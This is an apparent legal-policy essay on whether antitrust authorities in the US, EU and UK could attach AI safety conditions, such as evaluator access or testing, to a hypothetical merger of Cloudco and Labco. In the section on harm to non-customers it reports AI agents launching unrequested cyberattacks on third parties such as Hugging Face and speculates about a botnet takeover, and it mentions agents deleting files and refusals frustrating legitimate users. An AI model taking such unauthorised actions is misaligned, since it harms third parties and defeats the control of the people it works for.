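The FTC could require a safety condition if it found that several labs had tacitly agreed to shorten their safety tests, so that none of them would lose time to a more careful competitor. A merger would make such an agreement easier to keep. The FTC could then require Cloudco to maintain Labco's testing programme, and even its evaluator, because this would make it harder for the labs to keep shortening their tests together. This argument has the same structure as the one in Omnicom, though the remedy is arguably more closely linked to the harm.

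According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, AI companies have asked the US government for antitrust exemptions so that they can agree on limits to AI development. FTC Chair Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both these exemptions and more safety regulation.

His view of the advertising industry suggests that a safety clause requiring Cloudco to follow standards written jointly by the leading labs could look like collusion. The FTC treated the work of the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an industry group concerned with harmful content, as evidence of collusion. Putting the tests in the order itself would be safer.

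The constitutional objections would be weaker for some safety clauses than for the Omnicom order. A duty to run tests or admit an evaluator mostly governs conduct rather than speech. A duty to publish the results compels speech, and limits on what a model may tell its users would invite a First Amendment challenge. The *Nollan* argument applies most strongly to compute-sharing, because a company that must give away 1% of its capacity gives up property in return for permission to merge. But *Nollan* was about land, and it is uncertain whether courts would apply it to a merger settlement.

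### Court review of Justice Department settlements

When the Justice Department settles a merger case, a judge must approve the terms. Congress created this review in the Tunney Act of 1974, after the Nixon administration let the conglomerate ITT keep an insurance company amid accusations that ITT had offered to help pay for the Republican convention. The department must publish the proposed settlement at least 60 days before it takes effect, explain any unusual provision, describe the alternatives it considered, and respond to public comments. The companies must disclose their lobbying. The judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest, based on its effects on competition and "upon the public generally". That phrase gives a judge some discretion to count a safety benefit.

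Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) nearly tested what US agencies may require when it tried to settle a merger case. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop HPE from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organisations. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), HPE offered a software licence and an "Invest in America" plan. The plan included more than $70 billion of investment over five years, a bigger factory in Wisconsin and $50 million for engineering courses. In a draft sent in May, HPE accepted that its promises on visas, education grants and American jobs would be legally binding.

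HPE itself was asking for these conditions, which were not about competition. Gail Slater, who ran the department's Antitrust Division, "objected vehemently", according to one of her deputies. Another deputy, William Rinner, said in a speech that June that the division would not "leverage the threat of law enforcement to accomplish policy objectives" that were clearly beyond the law. HPE then bypassed them and went to more senior officials, who settled within weeks. HPE agreed to sell its Instant On business line and license some of Juniper's software. The investment plan was still in HPE's draft on the last day of talks, but the department appears to have removed it before filing. The department also dropped a promise not to raise prices, and HPE's chief legal officer assumed that officials did not want to set a precedent.

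A group of states intervened to oppose the settlement, and their investigation uncovered most of this. Judge P. Casey Pitts still approved the settlement on 12 August 2026. He reasoned that the government might have lost at trial because the companies' market shares were fairly low, and that it could drop the case entirely if he refused. He also thought a buyer might use the divested assets to compete, and the Daily Journal quotes his view that the sale of Instant On "could nonetheless promote competition in the market to some extent".

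Judge Pitts also found that the parties had broken the Tunney Act's disclosure rules. HPE had not disclosed contacts with intelligence and defence officials, and the department had not listed the investment plan among the alternatives it considered. She did not reject the settlement over either failure. Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports that legal experts wondered whether the Act still had any practical force.

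A judge this deferential would probably not reject an otherwise adequate settlement for containing a safety clause. But the department would have to publish and defend the clause, and on Judge Pitts's reading it would have to disclose even a safety offer it rejected. The bigger obstacle in HPE's case was that senior antitrust officials thought such terms did not belong in a merger settlement. They lost the argument over the settlement as a whole (the department later fired Rinner), but the investment plan stayed out of the judgment.

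### Why the FTC's move to federal court matters

The Tunney Act covers settlements that "the United States" proposes to a court, which in practice means Justice Department cases. The FTC takes public comment on its in-house consent orders, including Omnicom's, but does not submit them to a judge for approval.

The FTC is changing how it challenges mergers. It used to ask a federal court to pause a deal while its in-house court decided the case. WilmerHale's *The FTC’s Henkel/A-Paint Challenge* (2026) explains that when the FTC sued in December 2025 over Henkel's purchase of A-Paint, it asked a federal court for a permanent injunction instead. The judge blocked the deal on 14 August 2026, according to ION Analytics, and MLex's *US FTC chairman commits to bringing deal challenges only in federal courts* reports that all future challenges will follow the same route. The American Hospital Association's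 *AHA Responds to FTC Chairman Comments on Mergers* quotes FTC Chairman Ferguson as saying he wanted to avoid constitutional challenges to the in-house system and meet the same standard as the Justice Department.

A federal judge, rather than the FTC commissioners, will now impose any conditions in a contested merger case. The judge will apply the rule from *du Pont* and *Ford*, which is stricter than the "reasonable relation" test from *Jacob Siegel* that the commissioners had to meet.

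Settlements have changed less. Ferguson cites an in-house order from May 2026, in a case involving Garage Topco and Cantaloupe, so the FTC was still settling without a judge months after it sued Henkel. If the FTC settled a case that was already in court, it might need the judge to enter the terms, and *Local No. 93* would then apply. The FTC would therefore do better to settle before suing if it wanted to try a safety clause. That choice may not be the commissioners' alone, because, according to Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC*, they are no longer independent of presidential authority.

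### State attorneys general

States can also sue under the Clayton Act, even after a federal agency has approved a deal. California did this in 1988, when it challenged a supermarket merger just after the FTC had settled its own case. In *California v. American Stores* (1990), the Supreme Court held that courts can order a forced sale in such suits.

The 2026 fight over Paramount's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery followed a similar course. The Justice Department cleared the deal in June, as Bloomberg Government's *Bonta Calls DOJ’s Statement on Paramount Deal ‘Shameless’* (2026) reports. In July, 12 attorneys general sued over the loss of competition in film distribution and cable channels, according to *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit to Block $110 Billion Warner Bros./Paramount Merger* (2026) from the California Attorney General's office. They won a temporary restraining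 order within days. The companies then agreed not to merge until June 2027 or a court ruling, whichever came first, according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Deal Halting Warner Bros./ Paramount Merger* (2026).

A delay of that length is expensive, and the two sides settled on 21 September. The settlement included "some new commitments" (Grantham-Philips and Sisak, 2026, *States settle suit over Paramount-Warner merger, clearing key hurdle for $81B deal*). Manfredi and Cheng thought Paramount had got its deal "without sacrificing too much" (2026, *Breaking Down the Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger Settlement*). A federal judge approved the settlement, which Law360 describes as an attempt to ease concerns about competition in entertainment (*Paramount Gets OK On Deal With State AGs Over Merger*).

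An earlier California settlement went well beyond competition. In March 2020, after losing at trial, the state ended its case against the merger of T-Mobile and Sprint in return for low-cost phone plans, free internet access for poor households and protection for jobs in California. State attorneys general may be the American enforcers most open to a safety clause, because the Tunney Act does not apply to their settlements and they answer to voters who may care more about jobs or safety than about market shares. They may also hear about deals sooner, since Colorado and Washington now require companies to notify the state of certain mergers, according to Goodwin.

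### Which conditions could Cloudco face?

The table assumes that an agency or a state has a sound competition case against the merger. It lists compute for rival labs separately from compute for safety researchers.

| Condition | Imposed by a court | Agreed in a settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety commitment | No, except to preserve a business until its sale | Possible, if the complaint alleges harm to competition over safety |
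| Access for an external evaluator | No, with the same exception | Possible on the same basis |
| Compute for safety researchers | No | Doubtful, because it does nothing for competition |
| Compute for rival labs | Yes, if the merger threatens their supply | Yes |

Evaluator access looks like the most promising of the safety terms. Labco already provides it voluntarily, so the FTC could present the clause as preserving something customers valued and the merger put at risk. Cloudco would give up little by agreeing, and an in-house consent order would not need a judge's approval. A new promise, such as a larger safety team, would be harder to present as something the merger would take away.

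## What may the European and UK authorities require?

American companies can agree in a settlement to terms that no court would have ordered. The European Commission has less room to bargain, because under EU law even voluntary terms must address the competition problem the Commission has found. The CMA works under a similar rule in the UK. But an EU member state or a British minister can sometimes attach conditions to a merger to protect interests other than competition.

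### What the European Commission can accept

The EU Merger Regulation lets the Commission clear a deal with commitments under Article 6(2) in phase I and Article 8(2) in phase II. In both phases, the companies change their deal until it no longer raises the competition concern, and the Commission attaches conditions and obligations to hold them to their commitments. Under the Regulation's preamble, commitments should be "proportionate to the competition problem and entirely eliminate it". If the Commission's only concerns about Cloudco and Labco were the price of models and the supply of compute, a commitment to keep Labco's external evaluator would not eliminate either concern.

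Under its 2008 Remedies Notice, the Commission accepts promises about future behaviour only exceptionally, and it can reject a package so complicated that officials cannot tell whether it will work or whether the company is complying. When it does accept such promises, usually to give competitors access to something, it expects a monitoring trustee and often a fast arbitration procedure, so that the competitors can enforce the terms themselves. Arbitration suits a customer whose supplier has cut it off, but it is less clear who would bring a case over a skipped safety test.

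The Court of Justice has been somewhat more open to conduct terms. *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) concerned a carton maker's purchase of a company that made machines for plastic bottles. The Court held that the Commission should have considered the buyer's promises about its behaviour instead of dismissing them on principle. Those promises were about competition, so the case does not support a company that wants to promise something else.

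Cloudco could still put an evaluator clause in its offer, and the Commission could not stop it. But the Commission can attach conditions only to commitments that help make the merger acceptable, and it has to give reasons for its decision. If it did not rely on the safety pledge in those reasons, the pledge would have little more force than a public statement. If it did, it could fine Cloudco up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the pledge, and Cloudco might lose its clearance.

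### Health and the environment in Bayer/Monsanto

The Commission faced a similar request when Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. Campaigners sent it petitions, emails and postcards, many of them about pesticides, food safety and the environment. The Commission replied that these concerns mattered but that it had to judge the merger on competition alone. It added that other European and national rules existed to protect health and the environment.

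The remedy did touch on one of the campaigners' subjects, the weedkiller glyphosate. It was Monsanto's best-known product, and many campaigners wanted it banned. Bayer sold one of the few competing weedkillers, glufosinate, and was researching others. Because Bayer and Monsanto competed to develop such products, the Commission made Bayer transfer glufosinate and three lines of weedkiller research to BASF, so that another company would keep working on alternatives to glyphosate. The Commission took no view on whether glyphosate was dangerous.

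An AI safety condition could likewise be a by-product of a remedy for lost competition. For example, if Cloudco and Labco were both developing tools to detect dangerous behaviour in AI models, the Commission could order the sale of one of the projects. But it could not require better tools simply because the world needs them.

### The new EU merger guidelines

EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted new guidelines for assessing mergers in December 2026, replacing texts from 2004 and 2008, and that they apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027. The guidelines give more weight to innovation, investment and resilience, but they do not change the competition test, which only an amendment to the Regulation could alter. When the European Commission (2026) published the draft that April, it described the primary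 mission of merger control as unchanged.

The draft, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), lists things other than price on which companies may compete. They include quality, innovation, privacy, sustainability and resilience. Safety is not on the list, although the list is open-ended and safety could count as an aspect of quality. Each item matters only where companies in that market really do compete on it. (The Commission was free to revise the wording before December, so the draft is a guide to its thinking and not the final rule.)

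Resilience comes closest to AI safety. The European Commission's draft defines it as the internal market's ability to keep serving customers and to withstand and recover from serious shocks. Relevant factors include the cybersecurity of digital critical infrastructure and companies' incentives to invest in critical technologies. If the merger left European hospitals and power companies dependent on a single AI supplier, the Commission could argue that it weakened resilience. A commitment to protect Labco's models from theft or sabotage might then be part of the remedy. Testing whether a model helps people build weapons has a much weaker link to resilience in this sense.

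The new emphasis could also make conditions less likely. The draft treats some mergers as beneficial if they increase the companies' ability and incentive to invest in the security of critical infrastructure. Cloudco could argue that safety is a reason to clear the deal, because its computing power and Labco's safety researchers would achieve more together than apart. It would have to prove this, and show that customers would benefit and that the companies could not do the same without merging.

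The final guidelines also give gentler treatment to unproblematic deals involving research projects and innovative start-ups, under what the Commission calls an "Innovation Shield". Labco, at $80 billion, is too large to be called a start-up, but many of the small AI companies that larger ones buy for their staff and research could benefit. If the Commission clears such a deal unconditionally, it imposes no remedy that could include a safety term.

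### Data protection, the AI Act and *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*

A competition authority can consider other laws when it applies its own. The leading case began in 2019, when Germany's Bundeskartellamt told Facebook (now Meta) to stop combining data from Facebook accounts with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and other websites unless users freely agreed. The authority treated the practice as an abuse of Facebook's dominant position and relied on a breach of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to prove it. Meta objected that only data protection regulators could decide whether it had broken the GDPR.

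In July 2023 the Court of Justice sided with the Bundeskartellamt on this point. A competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse. The Court reasoned that access to personal data had become an important part of competition between digital companies, so an authority that ignored the rules on data would misjudge the market. But the authority has to cooperate with the data regulators:

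- If a regulator or a court has already ruled on the same conduct or similar conduct, the competition authority may not contradict the ruling, though it can draw its own conclusions about competition.
- If the authority is unsure what the ruling means, or a regulator is still investigating, it has to consult the regulator and may need to wait for its decision.
- If the regulator raises no objection or does not reply within a reasonable time, the competition authority can carry on.

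The same reasoning could plausibly apply to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A dominant lab that skipped its tests could release new models months before competitors that complied, just as Facebook could gain an advantage from data it had no right to combine. A competition authority might then cite the breach in an abuse case, after consulting the regulator. For these models, the regulator is the Commission, acting through its AI Office.

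*Meta* is harder to apply to merger review because it concerned a company's past conduct, whereas a merger authority has to predict future conduct. The Commission may base a merger decision on a forecast of unlawful conduct, but under *Tetra Laval* it must consider the company's deterrents as well as its incentives. The AI Act is one such deterrent, so to show that Cloudco would stop testing Labco's models properly, the Commission would have to explain why its own AI Office could not prevent that.

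A merger condition requiring a test adds little if the AI Act already requires the same test. If the Act does not require it, there is no breach to cite, so *Meta* does not support the condition. The Act mostly does not require evaluator access. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate its models, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to examine one, but the Act does not oblige a lab to give an outside evaluator access before every release.

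A merger condition that repeated an existing duty would still raise the maximum fine for breaking it. Under the AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with up to 10% of turnover for breaking a merger commitment. The higher fine alone wouldn't justify a condition, because the commitment would still have to solve a competition problem.

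The duty to cooperate carries over most easily. Merger officials could ask the AI Office whether Labco's testing was any good. Under Article 74 of the Act, the national authorities that police AI products must also report each year anything they find that may interest competition authorities.

### Can a member state add a safety condition?

National competition authorities generally may not review a merger that the Commission is reviewing. As an exception, Article 21(4) of the Merger Regulation lets member states protect "legitimate interests" other than competition. It lists three: public security, plurality of the media, and prudential rules (which keep banks and insurers financially sound). A member state can act on these without asking the Commission first. For any other public interest, it must notify the Commission and wait for approval. The Commission has 25 working days from a complete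 notification to decide.

AI safety is not one of the three interests, so a government would have to present it as public security or ask the Commission to recognise it as a new interest. Public security looks like the more promising route. The threat must be "genuine and sufficiently serious" and affect a fundamental interest of society, a standard that the European Commission took from the Court's case law. The threat from a model that could help someone attack a power grid might meet that standard, but a general worry that Cloudco cares less about safety than Labco does probably would not.

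The government would also have to connect the threat to the merger. In the draft guidelines, the Commission doubts that a measure genuinely protects public security if its conditions are unrelated to that interest, or if the companies' activities have no clear link to it. Because Labco's models can be dangerous whoever owns them, the government's best argument would be that Labco's evaluator is likely to lose access under Cloudco, and that a condition keeping the evaluator in place would prevent this.

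Recognition as a new interest would be harder to get because of the AI Act, though there are precedents. The European Commission accepted consumer protection and the supply of water as legitimate interests when a French company bid for Northumbrian Water in England. But the Commission explains that member states normally may not add stricter rules of their own where EU law already protects an interest comprehensively. The AI Act's preamble also describes the Act as preventing member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. The Act leaves national security to the member states, which is another reason to choose the public-security route.

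The condition must also be proportionate. The Commission regards a ban as more likely to break the rules than a condition with the same aim, which favours a modest testing clause. The condition must not discriminate either. The Commission is more suspicious of measures aimed at one merger than of general rules that happen to affect it, so it would be suspicious of a clause written only for Cloudco.

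Governments have rarely tested these limits publicly. The European Commission counts five cases since 1999 in which it formally found a violation of Article 21(4) or its predecessor, and two in which it approved measures that a government had notified. *Where national interest ends* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that member states commonly do not notify the conditions they impose when they screen foreign investments. One of the five violations involved conditions rather than a ban. In 2006 Spain's energy regulator attached conditions to the German company E.ON's bid for Endesa, a Spanish electricity company, and the Commission found that they broke Article 21. In 2022 the Commission used the article to make Hungary drop its opposition to an Austrian insurer's purchase of AEGON's business in the region.

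These were mostly disputes over buyers from other EU countries, whom EU law protects strongly. If Cloudco is American, a government has more freedom to act, although Freshfields notes that the case law behind this distinction is contested. The Commission also presumes that a security measure is lawful if the government adopted it after an investment review that followed the Commission's opinion on the deal.

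Article 21(4) permits a national measure, but the government also needs a national law that lets it impose one. Investment-screening laws generally apply when the target has a business in the country, so a French minister would have a much better chance of attaching a safety condition to an American takeover of Paris-based Mistral than to Cloudco's purchase of a lab in California.

### The CMA's duty in the UK

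The CMA may act only to "remedy, mitigate or prevent" the loss of competition it has found and any resulting adverse effect. In its December 2025 guidance, the CMA says a remedy should contain only the requirements necessary to do this. It aims for competition as effective as it would have been without the merger, and chooses the least costly and intrusive remedy that achieves that level of competition.

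The words "any adverse effect" give the CMA limited room to address safety. If it found that the merger would weaken competition between labs and lead them to test their models less thoroughly, the worse testing would be an adverse effect that it could address. It would prefer to restore the competition itself, for example by making Cloudco sell its own model business. In its guidance, the CMA says that a remedy that treats only the effects is less likely to be a complete solution.

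British law, like American law, lets companies agree to remedies that could not be imposed on them. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a CMA order can contain only the kinds of provision listed in a schedule to the Act, but undertakings that the companies offer can go beyond the list. An unusual clause that Cloudco agreed to would still need a competition purpose, because the same duty governs both orders and undertakings.

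The CMA can also weigh certain benefits to customers, namely lower prices, higher quality, greater choice and greater innovation. In 2017 it found that a merger of two hospital trusts in Manchester would harm competition, and that only prohibition would fix this. It cleared the merger anyway, because patients stood to gain more from better access and care than they would lose from weaker competition. The CMA can use this power to soften or drop a remedy to preserve a benefit that the merger brings, but not to demand a benefit, such as safer AI, as a condition of approval.

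### An investment plan as a remedy: Vodafone/Three

In the Vodafone/Three merger, the CMA accepted the companies' promise to invest £11 billion in their merged mobile network. The promise looked at first like industrial policy. The CMA predicted that, without remedies, average prices would rise by 5.5% at Three and 2.6% at Vodafone, according to Clifford Chance's *CMA clears Vodafone UK merger* (2024).

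The CMA agreed that the merger between Vodafone and Three could lower costs and improve the network, but did not trust the companies to deliver these benefits in full. The business case for the full plan was much weaker under different but reasonable assumptions, so the merged company might have cut its investment after approval. The CMA set out its concerns in September 2024. Two months later, it provisionally concluded that legally binding commitments could resolve them, according to its *How we are investigating the Vodafone/Three potential merger*. It cleared the merger that December.

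The main commitment was to carry out the full joint network plan over eight years. The CMA expected the other networks to respond to a better competitor by investing more, cutting prices or improving their service. That would take years, so the CMA added short-term protection for customers. Macfarlanes' *Three is the magic number* describes the two measures. One capped prices on selected tariffs and data plans. The other was a standard offer that guaranteed pre-set prices and contract terms to wholesale customers, the smaller phone companies that have no network of their own and rent capacity from companies that do.

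Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, and the CMA jointly oversee the network commitment, while the CMA alone polices the tariffs and wholesale terms, according to UKTIN's *CMA clears Vodafone / Three merger, subject to legally binding commitments*. The merged company must publish a progress report every year. Stuart McIntosh, who chaired the CMA's inquiry group, said the merger was "likely to boost competition in the UK mobile sector" if the companies accepted the measures.

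The CMA could make the plan binding because it had concluded that the investment would make the merged company a stronger competitor. The plan is therefore a precedent for requiring a company to spend billions of pounds on something useful, provided that the spending restores competition. A government might well have wanted the plan for the public benefit of better mobile coverage alone, but the CMA's power to impose it depended on the effect on competition.

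### What the December 2025 guidance allows

The CMA made this approach general policy in its 2025 guidance. It may now accept a remedy that secures a merger's benefits if it has strong evidence that those benefits depend on the merger, would help UK customers and would strengthen competition enough to prevent the harm. The remedy must also change the company's incentives in a way that is hard to reverse, and the CMA must be able to specify, monitor and enforce it.

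Suppose Cloudco offered to spend £500 million on testing Labco's models. The benefit might depend on the merger if Labco could not otherwise get the computing power. But the CMA would also need evidence that better testing would push other labs to compete harder, which requires customers who choose their AI supplier partly on safety. That benefit would then have to make up for the loss of Cloudco as a competitor in models. A testing programme could help push other labs to compete and still fall far short of offsetting that loss. It would also be easier to reverse than investment in mobile masts, since a company can close a testing team in a week.

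The guidance also lists circumstances that make conduct remedies less risky, which AI only partly meets. An arrangement that follows existing commercial practice is easier to accept, which favours keeping an evaluator that Labco already uses. It also helps if the industry is mature and stable, but frontier AI is neither. The third circumstance is a regulator with the expertise, powers and resources to supervise the remedy. Ofcom could fill that role for Vodafone and Three. The nearest equivalent for AI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It has the expertise but no statutory power to make a company cooperate.

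The construction group Bouygues's purchase of Equans in 2022 was a smaller case than Vodafone/Three, but its remedy is closer to evaluator access. The two companies had ties to competing bids for work on HS2, a high-speed railway. The CMA accepted undertakings under which an independent expert would assess the bids and determine which offered HS2 the best value. A British merger remedy can therefore rely on an outsider's technical judgement. However, the expert had only one tender to assess, whereas an AI evaluator would have to examine every new model over a period of years.

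### How a minister could add AI safety

A British minister can take a merger decision away from the CMA if the merger raises a "public-interest consideration" listed in section 58 of the Enterprise Act. The list now covers the media, financial stability and public health emergencies. Security cases now fall under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. AI safety is not on the list, but the minister can add it by order, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament.

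Ministers have used this power twice, both times in a crisis. In September 2008, Lloyds TSB agreed to buy HBOS, a bank close to collapse. The government intervened within days, and by late October Parliament had approved "the stability of the UK financial system" as a new consideration. The Office of Fair Trading, one of the CMA's predecessors, reported that the merger might substantially lessen competition, but Peter Mandelson, the business secretary, cleared it without an in-depth investigation. In June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers added the need to maintain the country's ability to combat public health emergencies, and the order took effect within days of its announcement.

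An order on AI could be equally short. It might add "the need to reduce the risk that artificial intelligence systems cause serious harm in the United Kingdom" to section 58. The Cloudco case would then go as follows:

1. The minister gives the CMA a notice that names AI safety as a consideration. As in 2008, this can happen before the order is in place, but Parliament must approve the new consideration within 24 weeks or the minister has to disregard it.
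2. The CMA investigates competition as usual. It reports to the minister and summarises what other people have told it about safety.
3. The minister must accept the CMA's findings on competition, but decides what the public interest requires. The minister can clear the deal, accept undertakings from the companies or send it to phase 2.
4. After phase 2, the CMA's independent experts report on both competition and safety and recommend what to do. The minister normally has 30 days to make the final decision, and can reject their advice on the public interest.

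This route is much wider than the CMA's own. The minister could impose a safety condition even if the CMA found no harm to competition. The minister could also allow a merger that harms competition because it served the new aim, as Mandelson did. If Cloudco persuaded the minister that Labco would be safer inside a richer company, the minister could use an AI safety consideration to remove remedies.

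The condition would still have to address something the merger caused. A minister could require Cloudco to keep Labco's evaluator and safety policy, because the takeover puts both at risk. A requirement to give independent researchers free compute would be harder to justify, because Labco gave them none before the deal.

The deal must normally also count as a merger under the Act. A new consideration would not have applied to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI or Amazon's investment in Anthropic, because the CMA could not review either. Ministers can also change the size thresholds by order, and have done so for AI. Between July 2020 and January 2022, a British AI developer with a turnover of more than £1 million could be large enough for a merger review, while most other companies needed more than £70 million. The government set the lower threshold for national security reasons and removed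 it when the new security law took effect.

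## Is AI safety a matter of competition?

A British minister would need Parliament's approval to attach a safety condition to Cloudco's purchase of Labco, but a competition authority could use its existing powers if it could show that the merger would make AI less safe by weakening competition. The condition would then address a loss of competition, as merger remedies usually do. This argument depends on whether AI companies compete on safety, and some people who worry about AI believe that competition makes it more dangerous.

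### How a merger can make a safety cut pay

Suppose Labco is still independent and its managers are thinking of cutting some of its safety work. The cut would save $10 million a year, but customers worth $15 million in annual profit would leave. Labco would be $5 million a year worse off, so it keeps the work.

Now suppose Cloudco owns Labco and 40% of the departing customers would switch to Cloudco's own models. If both businesses earn the same margin, Cloudco gets back $6 million of the lost $15 million.

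| | Labco alone | Labco owned by Cloudco |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on safety work | +$10m | +$10m |
| Profit from customers who leave Labco | −$15m | −$15m |
| Profit from those who switch to Cloudco's models | none | +$6m |
| Result of the cut | −$5m | +$1m |

The cut is now profitable, even though customers dislike it as much as before. Economists call the 40% a diversion ratio, and competition authorities often estimate such ratios to predict whether a merger will raise prices. In this example, the cut is profitable whenever the ratio is above one third.

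But the merger changes the decision only within a fairly narrow range. If the departing customers were worth less than $10 million, Labco would have made the cut while it was independent. If they were worth more than about $16.7 million, Cloudco would keep the safety work too, because its loss, 60% of their value, would exceed $10 million. An authority would need good evidence to place a real company inside that range. It would also have to consider that a scandal over Labco's models might frighten customers of Cloudco's large cloud business.

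Even if the authority proved its case, it would probably rather make Cloudco sell its own model business than accept a promise about safety work. After a sale, customers who left Labco would go to another company, so cutting safety work would no longer be profitable.

### Harm to people who are not customers

The table includes only money that Labco or Cloudco gains or loses. Suppose the cut also created a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a cyberattack that cost strangers $100 billion. The expected harm would be $100 million a year, ten times the saving, but neither company's calculation would include it. Competition can protect these people only when the safety work that customers pay for happens to protect them too.

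Much of the harm that worries AI researchers falls on people who are not customers of the lab that causes it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of the people who paid for that damage would have no contract with the lab responsible, so they could not respond by taking their business elsewhere.

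Liability law can make firms take some of this harm into account. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, argues that product liability and market pressure already discipline the labs (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The EU applies strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, according to the same article. But liability gives a merger authority little basis for intervening, because Labco would owe the same damages whoever owned it. The merger might even help, because Labco is worth $80 billion and could not pay a $100 billion judgment, whereas Cloudco perhaps could, and so would have more reason to prevent the attack.

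### Privacy in Microsoft/LinkedIn and Google/Fitbit

Privacy is the closest precedent because, as with safety, a company can quietly make it worse without changing its price. The FTC accepted in 2007 that companies might compete on privacy. The European Commission went further in December 2016, when it cleared Microsoft's $26 billion purchase of LinkedIn in phase I.

The Commission feared that Microsoft would install LinkedIn on Windows computers, build it into Office and deny competing networks the same integration. LinkedIn might then grow until its competitors could not survive. One of them was Xing, a German network that appeared to offer its users more privacy. The Commission treated privacy as an important parameter of competition between professional networks, so the loss of a more private competitor would deprive users of a choice they valued.

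Microsoft's commitments lasted five years and applied in the European Economic Area. Computer makers could choose not to install LinkedIn on Windows, and users could remove it. Competing networks could still work with Office as before, and gained access to Microsoft Graph, which lets developers reach users' data with their consent. The Commission used these terms to protect privacy by protecting competitors that might offer it, but none of the terms limited what LinkedIn itself did with personal data.

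One condition of Google's $2.1 billion purchase of Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, looks much more like a privacy rule. When the Commission cleared the deal in December 2020, after a phase II investigation, Google promised not to use health and fitness data from European users' devices to target advertisements. It had to store this data separately from data used for advertising and let users decide whether other Google services could use it. Google also promised to keep giving other companies' health apps access to Fitbit data, with users' consent, and to let competing wearable devices work with Android phones.

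These commitments last ten years, and the Commission can extend the advertising one by up to ten more. The Commission wanted the advertising commitment to protect competition, though, because Google already knew so much about its users that adding their heart rates and sleep patterns would make it harder for other advertising companies to compete. Australia's competition authority rejected a similar offer from Google that month because it doubted it could monitor and enforce the promises.

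Both cases help the argument for a safety condition. Google/Fitbit is a precedent for a term that protects the public directly, provided it also solves a competition problem. Microsoft/LinkedIn suggests a theory of harm. If Cloudco could deny compute to a lab with a better safety record than Labco's, the Commission could argue that customers would lose the safer product. But the remedy would then be access to compute for the competing lab, and the order need not mention safety.

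### Do buyers choose models on safety?

An authority can use these precedents only if customers care enough about safety to change supplier. Some evidence suggests they do. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American corporate technology buyers in 2024. They most often gave "security and safety" as a reason for moving to a new language model (46%), just ahead of price (44%) and performance (42%).

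Menlo's earlier survey is weaker evidence that labs compete on safety than it appears, because the answer combined safety with security. A company that worries about leaks of its own data may have no view on whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Menlo's 2025 follow-up put much more emphasis on performance and found that only 11% of buyers had changed supplier in the previous year. If customers rarely leave, a lab can cut its safety work without losing many of them, so the cut could be profitable even without a merger.

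The labs' own statements might carry more weight with an authority. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", which he calls a race to the top. A statement like that in a merging company's files would help the FTC argue that safety is a matter of competition. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. But its models are also very capable, so its sales alone can't show how many customers chose it for safety.

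Better evidence probably exists, but only an investigator could obtain it. Labs keep records of the contracts they win and lose, and large customers send them questionnaires before they buy. An authority could check whether customers ask for outside test results, and whether any left OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

A competition authority would probably find that customers care about some kinds of safety much more than others. A company that gives an AI agent access to its files has good reason to want one that follows instructions and doesn't delete files it shouldn't. Work on that problem may also make the agent less likely to attack third parties. But refusing to help with dangerous biology does little for most customers, and those who do legitimate biology may find the refusals a nuisance. The competition argument is therefore better suited to a condition about agents that exceed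 their instructions than to one about weapons.

### Denying compute and access

A merged company can also harm competition by refusing to supply something that others need, which lawyers call foreclosure. An authority usually checks whether the company could cut off its competitors, whether doing so would be profitable, and whether customers would suffer as a result.

In Cloudco's case, the first two would not be hard to show. The two other labs that rent compute from it would struggle to move to another provider quickly. Refusing to serve a customer normally costs a supplier the profit on that customer, but when AI chips are scarce, Cloudco could rent the same machines to somebody else within days. It would lose almost nothing, and would gain whenever a customer of the weakened lab switched to Labco. Regulators are also concerned about foreclosure in AI. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes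 authorities on both sides of the Atlantic as investigating the risk that companies will monopolise key parts of the AI supply chain.

Access to models raises the same problem. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic was protecting itself from a competitor, which was not obviously unlawful, but the episode shows how quickly an expected change of owner can end an arrangement that another business depends on.

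Safety researchers fit the theory less well. They buy compute and model access, so an authority could count them as customers who would get worse terms. But they are a tiny part of the market and they don't compete with Labco. If Cloudco raised prices for everyone, the remedy would protect researchers along with other buyers. If Cloudco shut out only researchers, perhaps because their findings were embarrassing, the effect on competition would be hard to find.

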